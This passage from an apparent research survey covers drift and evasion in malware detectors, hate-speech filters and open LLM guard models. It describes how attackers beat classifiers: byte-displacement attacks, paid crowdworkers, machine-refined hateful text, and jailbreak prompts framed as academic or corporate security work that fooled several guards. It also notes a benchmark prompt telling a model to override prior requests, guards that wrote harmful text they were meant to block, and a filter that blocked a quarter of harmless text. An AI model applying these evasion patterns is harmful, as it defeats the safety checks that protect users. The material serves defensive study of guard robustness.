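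Even with everything labelled, DREBIN scored 0.82, well below the 0.91 it scored on shuffled data. Each month seems to include some malware that training on earlier months doesn't prepare a detector to catch, however good the labels are.

Quarantining uncertain apps instead of classifying them was a poor tradeoff here. DREBIN scored 0.72 with 10,283 apps quarantined, but 0.80 after 7,189 apps were labelled and used for retraining. MaMaDroid's score fell with quarantining, perhaps because it made many of its errors with high confidence. The quarantine scores also cover only the apps the detector classified. Quarantining would suit a guard model even less, since the user is waiting for an answer.

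Changing the mix of the training data also helped, and it required no new labels. Raising the share of malware from 10% to 25% increased DREBIN's score from 0.58 to 0.62, and raising it to 50% increased MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.53. But false alarms over the two years also rose, from 965 to 2,156 for DREBIN and from 274 to 4,160 for MaMaDroid.

### Choosing which apps to label

Labelling the least certain apps can miss errors that a detector makes with confidence. Chen and colleagues found an example in their data from 2012 to 2018. In June 2014, the Mecor ransomware family accounted for 47% of the malware that their detectors missed. A simple linear classifier missed every Mecor sample that month and never selected one for labelling. Its scores stayed low for the rest of the year.

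Chen and colleagues designed a detector to avoid this. It has an encoder that turns each app into a point, and training adjusts the encoder so that the distance d between two points reflects how similar the apps are. The training penalty depends on the pair:

- for two apps from the same malware family, d;
- for two harmless apps, or malware from two different families, max(0, d − m);
- for one malicious and one harmless app, max(0, 2m − d).

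If the training succeeds, malware from the same family ends up close together, all malware stays loosely grouped, and harmless apps sit at least 2m from any malware, where m is a fixed distance. A family the detector has never seen should then land nearer to the old malware than to the harmless apps.

The same penalties help choose which apps to label. The system provisionally assumes its prediction for a new app is correct, then computes the penalties between that app and its nearest neighbours in the training data. If an app predicted to be harmless is surrounded by known malware, the penalty is high and the app goes to an analyst. This detector also missed every Mecor sample in June 2014, but it sent some of them for labelling, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July.

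The table compares the detector's miss rate, the share of malware it failed to flag, with that of the linear classifier, the best earlier method in most comparisons. Each month a simulated analyst labelled a fixed number of apps, and Chen and colleagues retrained the detector and tested it on the following month's apps. They repeated the experiment on a second collection, testing on apps from July 2020 to December 2021.

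| Labels a month | Linear classifier, 2013–2018 | New method, 2013–2018 | Linear classifier, 2020–2021 | New method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

The false-positive rate stayed below 1% throughout. Without updates, the average miss rate on the older collection was 38%, so even 50 labels a month removed more than half of the misses. At 200 labels a month, the new encoder alone reduced the miss rate from 14.1% to 11.9%, and the new way of choosing apps, with a simpler encoder, reduced it to 11.0%. The newer collection was much harder, and increasing the budget from 50 labels a month to 200 did not improve the new method's results there. A labelling budget that works in one period may therefore be too small in another.

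Real analysts would probably do worse than the simulated one, which gave the detector its answers within the month, using VirusTotal verdicts that Chen and colleagues looked up years later. Those verdicts take about a year to settle, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite.

The labeling budgets don't carry over easily to guard models either. Fifty apps were about 1% of a month's apps in the older collection, and one app in ten was malware. A service that handles a million prompts a day would have to label 10,000 a day to match that 1%, and far fewer than a tenth of its prompts would be attacks. The experiment doesn't show whether the number of labels or the share labeled matters more.

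DroidEvolver, a malware detector, saved labour by labelling its own training data, but Chen and colleagues report that later research found its labelling errors quickly poisoned its training. A guard model retrained on its own verdicts would run the same risk.

### New software or deliberate evasion

A detector can lose accuracy because attackers are evading it or because software has changed for other reasons. For example, criminals invent new frauds, and Android gains functions that developers of harmless apps adopt. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the total effect and could not separate these causes. They describe deliberate evasion as an artificial worst case of drift and leave it to other research. Chen and colleagues also excluded evasion from their experiments. Their family labels make it possible to trace a bad month to one malware family, but not to tell whether its developers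 were trying to avoid detection.

Malware authors who tried to avoid detection were presumably worried about commercial antivirus products, and few of them can have tested their work against a research detector. As with the archived spam, the detector's performance could therefore decline faster if attackers targeted it directly.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The best detector missed 1.7% of malware from held-out months of 2013 and 2014, 50.5% of malware from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% of malware from 2018 to 2025. Its false-positive rate fell over the same periods, from 2.7% to 1.9% and then 1.3%.

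Sethi and Kantardzic's first sign of adversarial drift was that only the malicious examples change. The steady false-positive rate fits that description, and Haque and colleagues think it probably held steady because harmless apps behaved more consistently over time. But a criminal who invents a new fraud without considering any classifier also changes only the malicious examples. The data don't show whether the malware changed in response to a detector.

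A developer who judged this detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was getting slightly better, even as it went from missing almost no malware to missing most of it. Anyone who runs a guard model could be misled in the same way.

F1 fell sharply in 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and fell again in 2024. These swings may partly reflect the data, because Haque and colleagues could find relatively little malware for 2017 and 2024, and a smaller share of malware lowers F1 even if the detector does no worse. For the same reason, their F1 scores are not comparable with those in *TESSERACT*, since malware made up about 37% of their collection. Miss rates don't depend on the share of malware, but they also varied a lot from year to year.

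In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) tried to collect evasive malware directly. Their dataset has 3.2 million files, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing, with the same number of files from each week. The test weeks include 2,709 files from 75 malware families absent from the training weeks, so researchers can measure performance on new families separately.

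Joyce and colleagues also provide a "challenge set" of a further 6,315 malicious files. No antivirus product on VirusTotal detected these files at first, but at least five unrelated products flagged each of them in a scan 30 or more days later. This set comes closer to isolating evasion, because every file in it got past real defences, though some may have done so simply because they were new. The set is also static, so it doesn't test a detector built today against attackers who adapt to that detector.

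The labels can also miss well-hidden malware. Joyce and colleagues count a file as harmless if no product flags it after at least 30 days, so malware that went undetected for longer would be labeled harmless. A detector trained on the dataset would then learn to let such malware through.

### Training on machine-made variants

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) studied only deliberate evasion in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*. They used 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020, so their results don't measure how well detectors catch malware from later years. Their main detector was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. With its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 96% of ordinary malware.

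Three kinds of automated attack altered malware without changing what it does. One rewrote instructions in place, one displaced blocks of code, and one padded the file with extra bytes. The attacks used full knowledge of the detector and could revise each file for up to 200 rounds. Against the original detector, displacement succeeded 90% of the time, padding 84% and rewriting 26%.

Lucas and colleagues then used adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacks made against its current version. For a detector f with parameters θ, the aim is to find

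min over θ of Σ [λ × max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) × L(f(x, θ), y)].

L is the size of the detector's error, y is the correct label, x is an original program, and x′ ranges over the altered versions the attack can produce. The inner maximum is the attacker's best move, so the formula is similar to the game Dalvi and colleagues studied with spam. In practice, half of each training batch was ordinary programs and half was altered ones.

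The obstacle had been the time needed to make the examples. At the rewriting attack's original speed, one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. The team cut this to between one and ten days by stopping each training attack after a few rounds, improving the code and spreading the work over more than 140 parallel processes.

After training each new detector, they ran new attacks against it, again for up to 200 rounds. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how much unaltered malware the detector still caught. The displacement and rewriting rows each average the results of four detectors.

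| Training examples | Displacement succeeds | Rewriting succeeds | Padding succeeds | Ordinary malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered files | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Rewriting | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Padding | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |
| Scrambled files | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |

Each attack succeeded less often against the detectors in the table that had trained on it. In the best cases, the success rate fell to 5% for displacement and 6% for rewriting. Protection against attacks missing from the training data was much less reliable. Training on displacement cut the success rate of rewriting from 26% to 15%, but padding still worked 65% of the time. Training on rewriting had almost no effect on displacement or padding.

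Lucas and colleagues suggest that training against one attack also protects against others that use similar techniques. Displacement and padding both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, so a detector that learns to discount such blocks becomes more resistant to both. This explains why training on rewriting attacks, which insert no blocks, didn't help, but not why training on padding protected against rewriting almost as well as training on displacement did. The tests used only 100 malicious programs, attacked five times each, so small differences in the table may be noise.

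Training protected the detector much more when the attacks targeted its weaknesses. Training on randomly displaced code reduced the success rate of displacement attacks only from 90% to 78%, while training on displacement aimed at the detector reduced it to 13%. Training on randomly rewritten code gave no protection. If guard models behave similarly, thousands of random paraphrases of old jailbreaks would help less than a smaller number of prompts that a program had refined against the current guard.

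The training attacks didn't have to be as strong as the ones the detector would face later. A single round of displacement in training was enough to reduce the success of 200-round attacks from 90% to 30%, and ten rounds reduced it to about 9%. They didn't even have to work as software. The "scrambled files" in the table had their most influential bytes overwritten with no regard for whether the program would still run, and training on them gave some protection against all three attacks. (It also did the most damage to ordinary detection of any row in the table.)

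Training on stronger attacks could make the detector worse. The padding row comes from training on files that had grown by 1%. When Lucas and colleagues added files that had grown by 3% and 5%, the detector's catch rate for ordinary malware fell from 96% to 17%, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time. A developer who looked only at the number or strength of the synthetic attacks in the training set would have expected the detector to improve.

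This was a harder test than a static test set because the attacking program responded to each retrained detector. But the program could only use the technique it already had, whereas a person who found displacement blocked would try something else. Lucas and colleagues came closer to this by testing the detector trained on all three attacks against malware altered with a mixture of techniques it had not been trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. It caught 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector.

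## Text filters trained against people paid to fool them

People can invent new techniques when a classifier blocks the old ones, unlike the programs that attacked MalConv. Between 2019 and 2022, several research groups paid people to write text that a language classifier would get wrong, retrained the classifier on that text, and had people attack the new version. This method is called human-in-the-loop adversarial data collection. The classifiers were small by current standards, and none of them guarded a chatbot against dangerous requests. But the experiments show how hard it was for people to beat a classifier just retrained on earlier attacks.

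### Retraining round by round

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a filter trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. They saw each verdict immediately and could use it to improve their next try. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the filter and started another round.

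In the first round, 74% of the workers' messages got past the filter. That fell to 31% after one retraining and 18% after two. The workers also wrote differently when they had a filter to beat. Of 3,000 offensive messages that a comparison group wrote with no filter involved, 18% contained a swear word from a standard list. Only 1.2% of the successful messages in the third round did, and more of them relied on negation.

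Retraining on the attacks also helped more than extra data alone did. On held-out attacks from the three rounds, a filter retrained on the attacks had an F1 score of 0.68, while one retrained on the comparison group's messages scored 0.42.

Dinan and colleagues then let the workers reply within a conversation. One worker told somebody who loved to read that reading the menu didn't count, which is only an insult in context. The workers' average score had fallen from 4.56 out of 5 to 1.6, but it now rose to 2.89, even though the filter had trained on all three earlier rounds. The share of messages that got through rose to 77%, which is hard to reconcile with that score, so the size of the rebound is uncertain. The filter read one message at a time, so more training on single messages could not have fixed this. The team built a version that read the whole conversation, and it detected held-out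 attacks of this kind better, but they reported no new round of attacks against it.

Retraining also made the filter worse on ordinary text. The share of flagged Wikipedia comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%. One likely reason is that the workers wrote only offensive messages, while the harmless training examples came from friendly small talk, which seldom resembles abuse.

In *Learning from the Worst* (2020), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues had 20 trained annotators try to fool a hate-speech filter with hateful text that looked harmless and harmless text that looked hateful. The annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds. The filter misclassified 54.7% of the entries in the first round, 34.3% in the second, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth.

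The rounds are not strictly comparable. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label of an existing entry, and the annotators wrote these without seeing the filter's verdicts. The annotators also became more skilled, and in the last two rounds they took ideas from real hate sites. So the flat result at the end could mean that the filter had stopped improving, or that the attackers were improving just as fast.

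Vidgen and colleagues also tested each version of the filter on held-out entries from every round. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

| Test entries from | Original filter | Retrained after round 1 | Retrained after round 2 | Retrained after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Round 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
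| Round 3 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Round 4 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The first retraining doubled the filter's score on the attacks used in it, but not on the attacks from rounds 3 and 4, where the score did not improve at all. A developer who tested only on held-out attacks from round 1 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The second retraining helped much more, even on attacks written afterward. For round 2, the team gave annotators a list of 22 tricks and difficult cases from earlier research and introduced the label-reversing edits. A filter trained only on round 2's entries did about as well on rounds 3 and 4 as the final filter. This suggests the planned variety in round 2 mattered more than the number of rounds.

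The filter also learned the habits of particular annotators. In round 2, it performed substantially worse on text from people whose writing it had not trained on. After that, the team made sure that about half of each test set came from such people. The filter has nearly always never seen a real attacker's writing, so tests that reuse the same annotators are too easy.

On HateCheck, a fixed set of 3,728 test sentences, accuracy rose from 60% to 95% over the four rounds. The list of tricks in round 2 covered many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, so HateCheck is not a fully independent test here. A high score also shows only that those particular weaknesses were absent.

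Later studies repeated the method successfully but kept finding new weaknesses. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) showed that existing hate-speech detectors did poorly on hate expressed with emoji. Training on 5,912 new adversarial examples substantially improved their performance on such hate, with little loss on plain text. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) applied the method in German, using four rounds and 10,996 examples, and improved detectors by 18 to 20 percentage points on its own test set and on HateCheck. Its annotators worked faster and wrote more useful attacks when the researchers suggested candidate sentences.

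### Are attacks better training data than ordinary examples?

Attacks take longer to write than ordinary examples, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between them. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested models that answer questions about a passage. They randomly assigned workers to write either questions that would fool a model or ordinary questions about the same passages. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets but usually did worse on 12 datasets from other sources.

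That experiment had only one round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* to see whether the benefit would grow. Their task was language inference (deciding whether a statement follows from a passage), so their results bear only indirectly on safety filters. To keep the long experiment affordable, they used just ten passages. They collected 550 statements per round from each of three groups of workers. One group had no model to fool, another attacked the same model throughout, and the third attacked a model that the team retrained after every round.

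The final test used about 1,000 statements that researchers wrote to be difficult but not to fool any particular model. For the first four rounds, the ordinary statements were the best training data. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People were right 93.2% of the time. Each attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement, but Wallace and colleagues judged the attacks better value because adding ordinary statements had stopped helping much by then.

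Attacks on the model that never changed were less useful, probably because people who find a trick that works have little reason to look for another until it stops working. Vidgen's annotators reused whole sentence patterns, changing only the name of the group, until the team banned the practice. In Wallace's experiment, the statements aimed at the updated model grew more complex from round to round, while those aimed at the fixed model did not. These results favour updating a guard model often while people are attacking it, rather than collecting a large batch of attacks on one version.

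Twenty rounds had made the model better on ten paragraphs, but on language-inference datasets about other passages, all three models did about as well as the model the team had started with. Such a narrow gain is a limitation for a guard, which has to handle any subject its users bring up.

### How long it takes to find a failure

The share of attacks that succeed is a poor measure of how much work each success took. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured that work directly. Their team at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, built a filter for a model that continued fan-fiction stories one sentence at a time. The filter had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The team wanted to see how close to zero the failures could get, and chose this task because ordinary contractors could recognise a failure.

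They added attacks to the filter's training data from three sources:

- 1,492 examples that contractors wrote by hand while watching the filter's score;
- 12,514 paraphrases of successful attacks, written by the language model GPT-3;
- 4,904 examples that contractors rewrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score.

People labelled all of these examples, which was especially important for the paraphrases. The team had kept only paraphrases that the filter accepted, and the labellers found an injury in 21% of them. Labelling every paraphrase of an attack as an attack would have taught the filter to block a lot of harmless text.

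Before this training, contractors without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure. Afterwards they took 44 minutes, though that average comes from few attempts and its 95% confidence interval runs from 31 to 67 minutes. Contractors with the tool took 13 minutes before the training and 26 after it. The training roughly doubled the time attackers needed, and the tool cut that time by a third or more. On average, contractors with the tool needed only 6 minutes longer to beat the final filter than contractors without it had needed to beat the original.

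In a larger test with the tool, contractors took longer to find failures after each source was added, including the machine-written paraphrases. They didn't know which version they were attacking. This is some evidence that synthetic attacks can help against people trying to beat the filter, although GPT-3 was paraphrasing attacks that people had already found. An attempt to train a language model to invent its own attacks failed. The model often produced harmless text that one classifier wrongly flagged, and its outputs became repetitive.

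The time people took to fool the filter was a more sensitive measure than its accuracy on ordinary examples. The original and final filters each missed two of 2,447 ordinary examples with injuries, so that test showed no difference between them. Both missed so few partly because the team had set a very strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. That hardly matters for a story generator, which can produce another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of innocent requests would lose users.

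But the time needed to find a failure also depends on the attacker, and an average gives borderline and glaring failures equal weight. The failures contractors found in the final filter tended to be milder or more indirect, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the adversarial test examples and only 0.39% of the ordinary ones, so some of the "failures" were arguably disputes about the definition. When the researchers used the tool themselves, with different strategies, they found more direct injuries than the contractors had. The contractors' times therefore probably overstate how long a more skilled attacker would need.

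Even 44 minutes of attackers' time is short if a single failure would be a catastrophe. Anthropic also measured attackers' time when it later tested its Constitutional Classifiers, but in thousands of hours.

### Machine-written examples and human writers

Paying people to write attacks is slow, so other researchers had language models write the training examples. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used GPT-3 to produce 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, half meant to be hateful and half harmless. They gave GPT-3 human-written sentences about a group and had it write more like them. About 98% of the generated sentences contained no slurs or swear words, so a detector couldn't rely on a list of bad words.

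For 14,174 of the sentences, they also set GPT-3 against an existing detector, HateBERT. At each step, a program scored the candidate next words by

0.5 × log P(word | text so far) + 0.5 × log C(text with that word added).

P is the probability that GPT-3 assigns to the word, and including it keeps the sentence fluent. C is the probability that the detector assigns to the wrong verdict, which is "harmless" for a sentence meant to be hateful. In a small comparison, 26.4% of the sentences made this way fooled HateBERT, compared with 16.8% of those GPT-3 wrote without the detector. But the method also tended to produce sentences that were in fact harmless. Annotators judged only 40.3% of the sentences meant to be hateful as hateful, compared with 67.7% without the detector.

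Hartvigsen and colleagues trained two detectors on the sentences with their intended labels, despite these errors, and tested the detectors on three collections of human writing. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media posts | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Tweets with implicit hate | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
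| Vidgen's adversarial entries | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen's own machine-written sentences | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both detectors improved on all the human writing, so what they learned from GPT-3's text transferred. But they improved far more on ToxiGen's own sentences.

People wrote many of Vidgen's entries to fool Vidgen's own filters, so the entries are only a static test set for the detectors that Hartvigsen retrained. The result on them therefore doesn't show how well those detectors would resist people trying to fool them. Somebody attacking the retrained HateBERT could drop every sentence it blocked and build on the ones it missed. With an AUC of 0.66, it would still score a hateful entry below a harmless one about a third of the time, which leaves an attacker many examples to build on. Even a higher AUC wouldn't show that a detector resists attackers, because it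 averages over existing sentences and an attacker can write new ones. Dinan's workers did this when they started using the conversation to make innocent words insulting.

Measuring resistance requires letting people attack the model after it has trained on the synthetic data. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues did this for question answering in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021). They trained a generator partly on questions that people had written to fool earlier models, then used it to write 314,811 new ones. Crowdworkers were randomly assigned to different models and earned a bonus for each question that a model got wrong. They fooled a model trained on human-written questions, including the adversarial ones, 17.6% of the time. Adding the synthetic questions to the training data reduced this to 8.8%.

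This is the best evidence from the period that training on machine-made attacks can help against live human attackers. The task was easier than guarding a chatbot, since each worker could ask at most 50 questions and each question needed a clear answer in a short passage. The generator also depended on attacks people had already written.

When Bartolo and colleagues added another 1.5 million generated questions about other passages to the training data, workers fooled the model 12.3% of the time, up from 8.8%. The models with and without the extra questions scored almost the same on fixed sets of human-written adversarial questions, so a developer using only those tests would have had no reason to choose the one that people found harder to fool.

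Hate-speech detectors now also face attackers who use language models. *HateBench* (2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 machine-written samples and found the detectors weak against automated campaigns, especially when the attacker trained a copy of the detector and refined the text against it. According to *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), such attacks remain a threat, and releasing newer language models will not be enough to stop them.

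## Open guard models on prompts they had not seen

Several companies publish guard models that anyone can download, so outside researchers can test them on prompts the developers never saw. Most of these models were trained partly on machine-written text. The tests mostly use static test sets, which makes them easier to pass than the experiments with paid attackers, but some of the best-known guards still did badly.

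### What the guards learned from

Llama Guard, from Meta, and WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, are two of the most widely used guards. Mazza and Levi say such guards are typically trained on a mix of human-annotated and synthetic data. IBM took a similar approach with its own guard. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that the developers added synthetic examples to fill three gaps: pairs of harmless and harmful prompts that look alike, jailbreaks, and cases where a model answers from retrieved documents. To make the jailbreaks, they had language models rewrite plainly harmful prompts in subtler forms.

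Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was trained on 1.19 million examples, some human-annotated and some generated, though the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does not give the proportions. The developers divided their policy into narrow categories, collected a few seed prompts for each, and used language models to write more, sometimes around a required keyword. They generated the harmful answers with base models, which have had no safety training. They then labeled the examples by combining the votes of several Qwen models.

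*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard from Ant Group that learned only from machine-written text. The guard is built for AI agents, which can run code and use files or websites, so it looks for prompt injection, data theft and dangerous commands rather than offensive content. Its developers gave 74 open language models descriptions of 185 kinds of risk. Each model wrote pairs of requests, one risky and one harmless but similar in wording. Another model labelled every example, and the developers discarded those whose label differed from the intended one. They used the remaining attacks as seeds for a second round of generation. They then translated the examples into 132 languages and had a stronger model check all the labels again.

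Smaller guards also vary in their training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a Russian and English model trained on existing moderation datasets, translations, synthetic attacks and altered copies of other examples. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built two guards for applications at JPMorgan Chase, using harmless queries from the bank's logs and generated violations.

| Guard | Machine-written examples | Human-written or collected examples |
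|---|---|---|
| SingGuard-NSFA | All of about 1.2 million | None |
| Mazza and Levi's guards | All 1,000 for each rule | None, apart from a few unlabelled seeds |
| Fence, prompt injection | 500 attacks (50%) | 500 harmless queries from logs (50%) |
| Fence, off-topic requests | 250 violations (50%) | 250 harmless queries from logs (50%) |
| Qwen3Guard | Part of 1.19 million | The rest, split not published |
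| Granite Guardian | Look-alike pairs, jailbreaks, retrieval cases | Mixed with the generated examples |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Synthetic attacks, altered copies | Moderation datasets, some translated |

These figures cover too few guards to show whether a larger synthetic share makes a guard worse. The overall share can also hide a difference between the classes. Half of the Fence examples are real, but none of the real ones are attacks.

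### Sameness and wrong labels

One way to make generated text more varied is to use many generators. SingGuard's developers did this and also capped how much each generator could contribute in the second round. Mazza and Levi instead had a model list ways examples could differ, then requested examples of each. Their guard's accuracy rose as the list grew, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Lakara and colleagues tried to make generated attacks look like real queries. They gave a second model one real and one generated query, and it predicted which was which and generated an explanation. A third model used those explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, and the cycle repeated. The team then tested guards on real queries that people had labelled. Compared with training on text from a single pass through the generator, training on text from the repeated cycle raised macro F1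 (the average of the F1 scores for violations and harmless queries) from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic requests.

The off-topic test had 154 harmless queries and 46 violations, so a guard that never flagged anything would have scored about 0.44. The simpler method therefore taught the guard almost nothing useful. This may be because every violation in the training data was machine-written and every harmless query was real, so the guard could do well in training by telling generated text from real text. Fomin's collections allowed the same shortcut. Making the generated text more realistic makes this shortcut less effective.

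Generating more text with the same pipeline helped much less. SingGuard's developers trained one set of models on about 485,000 user requests from the first round of generation and another on about 935,000 from both rounds. On a benchmark built from other researchers' data, the second set scored only 0.1 to 1.1 F1 points higher, depending on model size.

Label errors can do more damage than a lack of variety in the examples. Mazza and Levi trained a guard on generated examples and measured its accuracy on a human-annotated test. It was 58% when the labels weren't checked, 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples, and 85% when a panel of models debated each label. Mazza and Levi think that a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgment. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) relies on this kind of self-review,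 with the generator reconsidering its own labels. A developer who uses self-review should check a sample by hand, although one ablation doesn't show that it always fails.

Qwen3Guard's developers cleaned their labels by splitting the data in half and using models trained on one half to relabel the other. They trained a stricter and a more lenient version, and marked examples the two disagreed on as "controversial", a third category between safe and unsafe. They later used a larger model to correct remaining errors, which raised average F1 by about 0.5 to 1 point.

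Public benchmarks have disputed labels too. In *JavelinGuard*, Datta and Rajasekar (2025) point to a prompt in WildGuard's test set that asks for help translating a historical novel. The benchmark labels it a jailbreak, but they consider it harmless. The prompt also tells the model to override all previous requests, so the label has some basis.

SingGuard's results show how a guard trained on generated text can look much better on its developers' own test. The largest model scored an F1 of 96.95 on a benchmark from a pipeline similar to the one that generated its training text, and 91.29 on the benchmark built from other researchers' data. The drop in F1 understates the difference because two thirds of the second benchmark consists of attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would score 80.5. The published precision and recall imply that the share of attacks caught fell only from 98.6%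 to 97.6%, while the false-positive rate rose from about 4% to about 33%.

The outside benchmark contains 3,435 prompts, made by translating 562 prompts from five attack benchmarks. Even the harmless ones therefore came from material about attacks and would probably look more suspicious than ordinary traffic, so the 33% false-positive rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Seven models voted on the labels, including both models that had checked the training data, so the test may still favour SingGuard over its competitors.

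### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) describes a broader test of ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts. The models came from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI, plus a community version of Llama Guard. Most of the prompts were already public, including harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023, another jailbreak collection, and harmless conversations.

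The other 145 prompts were new. Many presented a request as part of respectable work, such as academic research or corporate security testing, or used emotional pressure. Each guard processed each prompt once, and a program classified the output as "refuse" or "allow".

Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, ahead of WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. But its accuracy fell 57.2 percentage points, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Requests in a corporate setting were the hardest, with 96.8% of verdicts wrong across all ten guards, and the best guard caught a quarter of them. More than half of the verdicts on the old public jailbreaks were also wrong.

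Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's guard did so in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. They occasionally wrote the harmful text they were supposed to block. A developer can contain this failure by accepting only a fixed set of verdicts and blocking the prompt if the guard returns anything else.

Young also gave five of the guards their instructions in seven different formats. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across the formats, while Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied by 20.7. The choice of format is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen3Guard's fall on the new prompts.

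Young's explanation is that Qwen3Guard was fitted too closely to public benchmarks, perhaps because its training data contained their prompts. Such overlap, called benchmark contamination, makes a test score reflect memorization as well as skill. Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination and that the new prompts may be different in kind, but still recommends judging guards mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts. That would rank Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B first.

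### What the gap measures

Young's table of sources lists 145, 200, 500, 200 and 500 prompts, which add up to 1,545, not 1,445. The harmless prompts in that table add up to 610, not the printed 510. The breakdown by attack category does fit 1,445. It implies 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts, and 135 harmful and 10 harmless new ones.

Those proportions make the two accuracy figures hard to compare. A guard that allowed everything would be right on 500 of the 1,300 public prompts, or 38%, and on 10 of the 145 new ones, or 7%. Its accuracy would drop by almost 32 points, even though it could not tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in either set. That drop is larger than the one Young reports for four of the nine guards in the comparison, which omits the community version of Llama Guard. A guard that flagged everything would appear to improve, from 62% to 93%.

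The share of harmful prompts caught is a better measure, and Young's other figures are enough to estimate it. Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts, or 1,183, and on 91.2% of all 510 harmless prompts, or 465. Suppose it was right on x of the ten new harmless prompts. The number of harmful public prompts it caught is then

1,183 − (465 − x) = 718 + x,

which is 90% or 91% of 800. It was right on 49 new prompts in total, so it caught 49 − x of the 135 harmful ones, or between 29% and 36%. The same calculation for the other guards gives:

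| Guard | Gap in accuracy reported by Young | Public harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | about 50% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | about 59% | 47–55% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | about 22% | 19–27% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | about 33% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | about 82% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 | about 48% | 22–30% |
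| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | about 49% | 19–26% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | about 90% | 29–36% |

The larger Llama Guard shows no clear gap. It caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, and its reported fall of 26 points comes from the mix of prompts. About 700 of the 800 public prompts were jailbreaks, which helps explain why it caught only 22% of them. Fomin also found that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks.

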